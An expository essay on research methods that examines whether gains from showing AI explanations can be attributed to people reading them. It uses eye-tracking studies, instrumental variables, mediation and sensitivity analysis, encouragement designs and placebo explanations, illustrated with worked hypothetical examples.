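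Newell and Le Pelley ran an adjusted version of the experiment and found no effect on moral judgements once they included trials that had timed out, but they did find one on certain perceptual judgements. Pärnamets and colleagues had also reported results for all their trials, 53.8% and 53.3%, which were smaller than the main figures but still statistically significant.

Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had held firmer opinions on the questions, which came from a study in another country. They tested new and reworded questions on students and kept 36 moral questions on which the students split roughly equally. In the experiment, 56 students chose the target 62.7% of the time excluding timed-out trials and 52.3% including them. The 52.3% figure was statistically significant in a simple test, but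 not in a stricter one that allowed for differences between people and questions.

The students also answered ordinary yes-or-no questions, such as whether bacteria can live in boiling water. On these questions they chose the target 65.7% of the time without the timed-out trials and 49% with them, so leaving out those trials produced the entire apparent effect. Falandays and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated the experiment with a version of the attention model. When the two answers were equally good, the simulated choices matched the target in 56% of all trials, but in 80% after they removed the timed-out trials. When one answer was clearly better, gaze had less influence, yet removing those trials raised the figure even more, from 52% to 89%.

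Studies of explanations can go wrong in the same way. To study people who read the explanation, a researcher might keep only the answers for which people looked at it for at least a second. If people are more likely to read an explanation when they already lean towards the AI system's answer, the remaining data will contain too many people who were going to agree anyway.

Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018), in *The Power of Attention*, avoided both this selection problem and the weathervane problem. After a first study with interruptions, they showed 100 people the answers one at a time, in a sequence copied from the gaze of earlier participants who had looked freely. The new participants didn't control what they saw or for how long, so their own leanings couldn't affect either, and the researchers didn't have to drop any trials. On the moral questions, 53% of the time people chose the same answer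 as the earlier participant. On questions about helping others at a cost to oneself, there was no effect.

Ghaffari and Fiedler estimate that steering people's attention accounts for at most 11.32% of the link between attention and choice, and that it changed 1.19% of choices overall. They attribute the rest to preferences that form in other ways and guide where people look. If that is roughly right, most of the link between looking and choosing in ordinary gaze data isn't an effect of looking.

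### From snacks and moral questions to explanations

These experiments make it hard to treat a correlation between gaze and decisions as evidence that an explanation worked. We can learn much less about explanations from their effect sizes, because the participants looked at the options themselves, whereas an explanation is a reason for choosing an option. If extra looking gives more weight to what people already think, as it seems to with food, people would agree with the AI system more after a longer look at reasons they find convincing, and less after a longer look at reasons they find weak. A study that averaged over both might find almost no link between looking and agreement, even if looking affected the decision in both cases. Nobody seems to have tested this with explanations.

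Most of the choices also had no correct answer. In Shimojo and colleagues' experiment, longer viewing changed which face people found more attractive but not which one they judged rounder. Newell and Le Pelley, however, found an effect on some perceptual judgements. So it is unclear whether steering someone's gaze would affect a diagnosis or a Quizbowl answer in the same way, particularly if the person knows the subject well.

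The influence of gaze probably depends on the screen and the time available. In three food-choice experiments, Mormann, Navalpakkam and colleagues, in *Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice*, found that when people chose very quickly, the items' visual prominence influenced them more than their own preferences did. The bias was also stronger when people had other demands on their attention or only weak preferences. Quizbowl players may similarly have only a second to decide whether to buzz, so a brightly highlighted word might sway a hesitant player even if it isn't a good clue. Another food experiment, *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, compared a display that always showed both items with one that hid whichever item people weren't looking at. The bias was about half as large when both items stayed visible, as the question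 and the explanation usually do.

The biggest difference is that people learn almost nothing new from looking at a familiar snack for another half-second, whereas someone reading an explanation for the first time may learn a fact that settles the question. Reading it could therefore have a much larger effect than the two to four points found for moral questions, and that effect might depend very little on how long the person looks.

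Civai, Capraro and Polonio came closer to this situation in an experiment on how people respond to an injustice done to someone else, for example by punishing the offender or compensating the victim. People whose preferences matched information about the offender's payoff and punishment changed their behaviour when they were shown the victim's payoff instead. They had received a different fact, not just more time with an option they already knew. An explanation that points out something the user has overlooked could change a decision in the same way.

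## Whether the share of a gain due to use can be calculated

A randomised trial measures the effect of showing an explanation, and an eye tracker gives a rough count of who looked at it. Statisticians have developed several methods for other treatments, such as military service and job training, that could combine these two numbers to estimate how much of the gain came from looking. Each method relies on an assumption about results that nobody observes, so its estimate can be precise but badly wrong.

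### Dividing the gain by the share who looked

The simplest calculation is

$$\text{effect of looking} = \frac{\text{effect of showing}}{\text{share who looked}}.$$

In all three worlds, showing the panel raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, and 30% of people looked at it. If the panel affected only those who looked, they must have gained 6 / 0.3 = 20 points on average. This calculation gives the same answer in every world, but it is right only in world A. In world B looking has no effect, and in world C those who looked gain 34 points while everyone else loses 6.

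World A differs from the others because its panel does nothing to people who don't look at it, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction. In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993) use the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War to explain what the ratio means and when it fails. Men with low lottery numbers were more likely to serve, so a researcher can divide the difference in death rates between men with low and high numbers by the difference in the share who served. This gives an effect of military service only if the lottery number didn't affect men's health in any other way. It might have if, for example, some men stayed in college to avoid the draft.

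An explanation panel can break the restriction more easily than a lottery number can, since people may become more careful or more trusting just because the panel is there. Write Y(z, m) for a person's result, where z is 1 if the panel is on the screen and m is 1 if the person looks at it. The restriction is that

$$Y(1, 0) = Y(0, 0)$$

for everyone, so a panel that a person doesn't look at is the same as no panel. The textbook chapter *Framework for Instrumental Variables* puts it another way, which in this case means that looking must fully account for the effect of showing the panel. That makes the ratio useless for finding out how much of the gain came from looking, because anyone who calculates it has already assumed that the answer is all of it.

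We can work out how much a failure of the assumption matters. Suppose the panel's presence adds e points to everyone's accuracy, whether or not they look. The value of a look is then

$$\frac{6 - e}{0.3}.$$

Looking at the explanation adds 20 points if e is 0 (world A), nothing if e is 6 (world B), and 40 points if e is −6 (world C), where people who looked gained 34 and the others lost 6. Each one-point change in e changes this result by 3.3 points. If only 10% of people had looked, it would change the result by 10 points. The calculation is therefore least reliable when most people skip the explanation.

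The assumption that offering an explanation affects only the people who use it is safer when the explanation stays hidden until someone asks for it. In Mei and colleagues' study, volunteers had to click to see ChatGPT's reasons, so the reasons couldn't affect anyone who didn't click. If a trial offered such a button to a random half of its participants, dividing the gain by the share of that half who clicked would be fairly reasonable. The assumption could still fail if people trusted the AI system more because explanations were available.

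### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis allows the panel's presence to have an effect of its own. It splits the effect of showing into an indirect effect, which comes about through a variable on the path from treatment to outcome (the mediator, here looking), and a direct effect, which comes about in any other way. Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, define the two effects without tying them to a particular statistical model. Let M(1) record whether a person would look if the panel were on, and M(0) whether the person would look if it were off. One version of their definitions is

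$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)),$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0)).$$

The two add up to the effect of showing the panel, because the middle term, Y(1, M(0)), cancels. Nobody can look at a panel that isn't there, so M(0) is always 0. The middle term is therefore the result a person would get with the panel on the screen but without looking at it. We see this result for people who ignore the panel, but never for people who look.

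If we could see it for everyone, we could tell the three worlds apart. (The figures for world C assume that the lookers would also have lost 6 points if they hadn't looked.)

| World | Panel off | Panel on, nobody looks | Panel on, people look if they like | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 66% | 0 | 6 |
| B | 60% | 66% | 66% | 6 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 54% | 66% | −6 | 12 |

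Looking accounts for all of the gain in world A, none of it in world B and twice the gain in world C. The share in world C is 200% because looking raised accuracy by twice the net gain, while the panel's presence lowered it. Imai and colleagues point out that opposite effects can add up to a total close to zero, and that finding them is useful because a better design could give the helpful one a larger role. If a designer got everyone in world C to look, the panel would raise accuracy by 34 points instead of 6.

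Researchers usually estimate the indirect effect with two regressions. The first estimates how much showing the panel increases looking, which here rises from 0% to 30%, or by 0.3. The second predicts accuracy from whether the panel was on and whether the person looked. With the panel on, lookers score 80% and the others 60%, so the coefficient for looking is 20 points. The indirect effect is the product, 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, which is the whole gain, so the estimated direct effect is zero. This method would attribute the whole gain to looking in all three worlds, although none of it was due to looking in world B.

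This happens because the second regression treats looking as if it were random. Imai and colleagues need an assumption they call sequential ignorability, which has two parts. The first is that the treatment is as good as random, which is true in a randomised trial. The second is that the mediator (here, looking) is also as good as random among people with the same treatment and background characteristics. Randomising who sees the panel does not ensure this. In world B, the lookers were stronger players who would have scored 20 points more than the others anyway.

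A test of skill before the trial would help. If it accounted for everything that made lookers different, a comparison of equally skilled players in world B would correctly find that looking did nothing. If it accounted for only half of the 20-point difference, looking would still seem to be worth 10 points, and researchers would wrongly attribute half the gain to it. Researchers can't fix the problem by adjusting for something the panel may have changed, such as a person's confidence after seeing it. Imai and colleagues stress that no amount of data from the trial can confirm the second part of the assumption.

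John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha argue more broadly in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* (2010) that mediation analysis is likely to give biased answers when researchers only observe the mediator, and that experiments on the mediator have their own difficulties. An intervention meant to change one mediator may also change others, and the same change may affect people differently. They still see a place for research on mechanisms, but they think establishing one takes a whole programme of experiments rather than an extra regression at the end of a study.

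### How different the lookers would have to be

Researchers who can't test an assumption can still calculate how badly it would have to fail before their conclusion changed. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the panel example, suppose that lookers would have scored u points more than the others even if they hadn't looked. The indirect effect is then

$$0.3 \times (20 - u).$$

Looking accounts for all 6 points if u is 0 and for none if u is 20. A researcher who knows the players well might be confident that u is between −5 and 10. The indirect effect would then be between 3 and 7.5 points, so at least half of the gain would come from looking. This result depends on how well the researcher can justify the range for u, but readers can substitute their own values.

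Imai and colleagues use a more general version of mediation analysis on a trial of job-search workshops with 1,801 unemployed people. The trial's original researchers thought the workshops would reduce depression by making people more confident about looking for work. On a five-point scale of depression, Imai and colleagues estimate the part of the effect that came through confidence at −0.016, with a 95% interval from −0.030 to −0.002. Using random assignment to the workshops as an instrument instead requires assuming that the workshops worked only through confidence. Under that assumption, the estimate from the same data roughly triples to −0.047, with an interval that includes zero.

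Their sensitivity analysis uses ρ, the correlation between the parts of confidence and depression that the two regressions leave unexplained. Under sequential ignorability, ρ is 0. An unmeasured trait that makes people both more confident and less depressed, such as a cheerful temperament, would make it negative. The estimated indirect effect falls to zero at a ρ of −0.165 for the workshop group and −0.245 for the control group. Such a trait would produce a ρ of −0.165 if it explained about a sixth of the remaining variation in both confidence and depression. The result stops being statistically significant at a ρ of only −0.06 or −0.09. In another study that they mention, ρ had to be 0.48 before the effect reached zero, so the workshop result is comparatively fragile.

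### A film recommender and 277 participants

*When recommendations are explainable* (2026) used eye tracking and mediation analysis to study explanations of an AI system. In the study, 277 people used a film recommender. One group saw no explanation. The others saw a local explanation (why the system recommended this film), a global one (how the system works in general) or a joint one containing both, either as text alone or as text with illustrations. People who saw joint explanations understood the system better, trusted it more and had a more positive attitude towards it than the group without explanations. The study reports that visual attention mediated the positive effect of joint explanations on understanding.

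This study, which is part of Wang's dissertation *Is explanation the cure?* (2026), measured attention by how long people fixated on the explanation. People looked at joint explanations longer than at local or global ones. Those who looked longer also understood the system better, by both their own ratings and an objective measure. Wang takes this pattern to confirm that attention mediated the effect.

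The researchers controlled which version each person saw, but not how long they looked at it. So the experiment can show that joint explanations increased both looking time and understanding, but the link between looking time and understanding is a correlation. To interpret it as mediation, we have to assume that, after adjusting for measured characteristics, people who looked longer at a given version didn't differ in any other way that affected their understanding.

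Another study in the same dissertation gives a reason to doubt this. In an online experiment with a news recommender, people who knew more about AI understood the system better whether or not they saw an explanation. If such people also find explanations more interesting and look at them for longer, a mediation analysis that leaves out their knowledge will attribute some of their better understanding to attention. Differences in curiosity or conscientiousness could cause the same problem.

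Looking time also depends partly on how much there is to look at. A joint explanation contains more information than a local one, so it should take longer to read even if people read both with equal care. The extra time may then reflect the longer text, and the extra understanding may come from its content. That is still an effect of reading the explanation, but it isn't evidence that a design that kept people looking at the same words for longer would teach them more.

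The conclusion is plausible for objective understanding, because people can hardly learn how a recommender works from a paragraph they haven't read. But the correlation doesn't show how much of the gain is due to reading. For people's own ratings of their understanding, even the direction is less certain, because a screen full of reasons could make them feel better informed even if they don't read it.

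Looking time had no clear link with trust or attitude, which are closer to whether people follow a recommendation. Reading may still have affected trust. If confused people looked longer and trusted the system less, their confusion could have hidden a benefit of reading. Wang also reports an exploratory analysis in which explanations improved objective understanding, which improved perceived understanding, which increased trust. Each additional step requires its own assumption that nothing else caused the link.

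*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), another study of recommendation explanations, makes a weaker claim from its timing data. It treats the time an explanation stayed on screen as descriptive, not as a direct measure of attention or reading. Participants were also asked whether they would accept the recommendation before they were tested on what they had understood, so that the test questions wouldn't direct their attention to particular information.

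### Prompting a random half to look

To measure the effect of looking, researchers need to change how many people look. In an encouragement design, everyone has the explanation on the screen, and a random half also get a prompt, such as "Read the explanation before you answer". The design works even if some people ignore the prompt, as long as it persuades enough others to look. Suppose the prompt raises the share who look from 30% to 70%, and looking has the same effect on everyone within each world.

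| World | Accuracy without the prompt | Accuracy with the prompt | Difference | Difference / 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 74% | 8 points | 20 points |
| B | 66% | 66% | 0 points | 0 points |
| C | 66% | 82% | 16 points | 40 points |

The last column comes from

$$\text{effect of looking} = \frac{\text{accuracy with prompt} - \text{accuracy without prompt}}{\text{share looking with prompt} - \text{share looking without prompt}}.$$

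It gives the right answer in all three worlds. The panel is on the screen in both groups, so any effect it has just by being there cancels out. In world C, the answer is 40 points, which is the gap between looking at the panel and leaving it unread. Lookers gain 34 points compared with having no panel.

Imbens and Angrist (1994) showed that such an estimate is the average effect for people whose behaviour the random assignment changes. If the prompt never discourages anyone from looking, 30% of people look anyway, 30% don't look even when prompted, and the estimate applies to the remaining 40%, who look only because of the prompt.

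This matters because the gain in the original trial came from people who look without a prompt, and they may differ from people who need one. Suppose looking raises accuracy by 20 points for the first group but only 5 for the second, perhaps because they skim. The prompt would then raise overall accuracy by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, and the calculation would correctly give 5 points for the people the prompt persuaded. Applying that figure to the original lookers would attribute only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 of the 6 points to looking, when looking produced all 6.

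### When the prompt does more than make people look

The exclusion restriction still applies, but now to the prompt, which must affect decisions only by getting more people to look. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies any other effect of the prompt by 2.5. If the prompt also adds 2 points in world A by making everyone more careful, accuracy rises from 66% to 76%, and the estimate is 10 / 0.4 = 25 points instead of 20. In world B, where looking does nothing, the same 2 points would produce an estimate of 5 points instead of 0.

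Prompts can easily have side effects. An instruction to read the reasons may suggest that the reasons are good, so people who still don't read them might trust the AI system more. It may also make people who would have looked anyway read more closely, and any benefit they get from doing so raises the top of the fraction without changing the bottom. Spillner and colleagues worry that testing people's understanding of explanations would push them to engage with the explanations in more detail. An encouragement design could use that push as the prompt by telling a random half of participants to expect a test, but people who expect a test may take more care over the whole task.

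One remedy is to give everyone a prompt of the same length but direct half of them to something else, such as the instructions. Another is to use the layout instead of words, placing the panel near the question for half the participants and further away for the rest. People are less likely to infer a message from the panel's position, though a panel close to the question might distract even those who don't read it.

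Errors in the gaze data also distort the estimate. If the eye tracker misses one look in five, the recorded shares are 24% and 56%. Their difference is 0.32 instead of 0.4, so world A's estimate becomes 8 / 0.32 = 25 points. This exaggerates the effect of looking because the 8 points now seem to come from fewer people.

Encouragement also requires a lot of participants. The prompt changes the behaviour of only 40% of people, so the difference in accuracy is 0.4 times what it would be if researchers could switch looking on and off for everyone. The number of participants needed grows with the square of this, by about

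$$\frac{1}{0.4^2} = 6.25 \text{ times}.$$

Researchers need about 80 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80%, and about 510 to detect the difference between 66% and 74%. If the prompt raised looking only from 30% to 40%, the difference in world A would shrink to 2 points, and they would need about 8,700. Any side effect of such a weak prompt would also be multiplied by ten, so a pilot study to find a strong prompt is worthwhile.

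### Dropping the people who didn't look

Excluding participants who ignored the explanation breaks the randomisation, though researchers might be inclined to do it, as they would exclude people who clicked through an online survey without reading it. Suppose a panel has no effect on anyone. The 30% who look at it are strong players who get 74% of questions right, and the rest get 54%, so overall accuracy is 60% with or without the panel. If the researchers keep only the people who looked at the panel and compare them with the whole control group, they find a false gain of 14 percentage points.

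Nobody can identify the matching people in the control group, so the remedy is to keep everyone in the analysis and report the effect of showing the panel, even if that result is less interesting.

Researchers can safely exclude people who fail an attention check in the practice round, because the check comes before people are randomly assigned to see the explanation or not. They can also safely limit the analysis to cases where the AI system's suggestion differed from the choice people made before seeing it. Spillner and colleagues argue that, when people can form an instinctive view, only these cases test whether the explanation's content matters. The two groups stay comparable, but the result then applies only to disagreements.

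Excluding people whose eyes the tracker could not follow is safe only if the tracking failure is unrelated to the explanation. People lower their eyelids when they look down, so an explanation panel at the bottom of the screen could cause missing data. The people excluded would then tend to be those who read the panel most.

### Forcing people to look, or stopping them

An experiment can also control the mediator directly. *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* (Kosuke Imai, Dustin Tingley and Teppei Yamamoto, 2013) describes several ways to do this. In the parallel design, researchers randomly divide participants between two experiments. They randomise only the treatment in the first, and both the treatment and the mediator in the second. In the crossover design, each person takes part twice. Researchers first assign either the treatment or the control condition and record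 the mediator, then switch the condition while holding the mediator at its recorded value. This works only if the first round doesn't affect the second. Both designs have versions in which researchers encourage a change in the mediator instead of imposing it.

Randomly making people look doesn't by itself show how much of the gain came from looking. Keele, Tingley and colleagues warn in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention* that randomising both the treatment and the mediator isn't enough to identify a mechanism. Suppose looking adds 20 points for the 30% of people who choose to look and nothing for everyone else. If researchers made a random half of all participants look and prevented the other half from looking, they would find an average benefit of 6 points. Multiplying this by the 30% who normally look gives an indirect effect of 1.8 points. But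 the true average gain from looking in ordinary use is 6 points, because the people who choose to look are the ones who benefit. Bullock, Green and Ha raised this problem of effects that differ between people.

Explanations allow a simpler approach, because nobody looks at a panel that isn't on the screen. The only missing number is how accurate people would be if the panel were on but nobody looked at it. Testing a third group, who can see that there is a panel but can't inspect it, would provide that number. This group would score 60% in world A, 66% in world B and 54% in world C. Subtracting these scores from 66% gives the indirect effects of 6, 0 and 12 points, whether or not looking helps everyone equally.

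In practice, it is hard to stop people from looking at the explanation panel without changing anything else. Software connected to an eye tracker could scramble the text whenever a person's gaze came near it, but people would notice and might become annoyed or suspicious. The panel's presence would then affect them differently than a normal panel's would, much as a placebo explanation can fail when people recognize it as a placebo.

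No study of AI explanations seems to have used any of these designs to calculate what share of a gain was due to use of the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos came fairly close with an experiment that delayed advice about meals, but it delayed the AI system's suggestion along with the explanation.

### From looking to use

Even a perfect encouragement design measures the effect of looking at an explanation, not the effect of using it. Looking at written reasons may reassure people, or make them slow down and reconsider the question, whatever those reasons are.

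Researchers could isolate use by randomising both the explanation's content and the prompt. Some people would see the real explanation and others a placebo, and half of each group would get the prompt. Suppose we are in world A, where the panel's presence has no effect, and looking at the placebo adds 5 points because it makes people pause. Also suppose the prompt raises the rate of looking from 30% to 70% for both versions.

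| Version | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real explanation | 66% | 74% |
| Placebo | 61.5% | 63.5% |

The prompt adds 8 points with the real explanation and 2 with the placebo. The part of a look's value that depends on the content is therefore

$$\frac{8 - 2}{0.4} = 15 \text{ points},$$

out of the 20 that a look at the real explanation is worth. If the prompt also made everyone 2 points more accurate, it would do so with both versions, and the subtraction would remove it. The answer is still wrong if people see through the placebo, or if the prompt persuades more people to look at one version than the other. It is also expensive, since the researchers would need about 1,900 independent answers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point difference between 8 and 2.

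Researchers can calculate the share of the original gain due to use from the ordinary placebo comparison, without a prompt or an eye tracker. Here the content accounts for 66 − 61.5 = 4.5 of the 6 points, or three-quarters. They need the prompt and the eye tracker to estimate how much more the content would add if more people read it.
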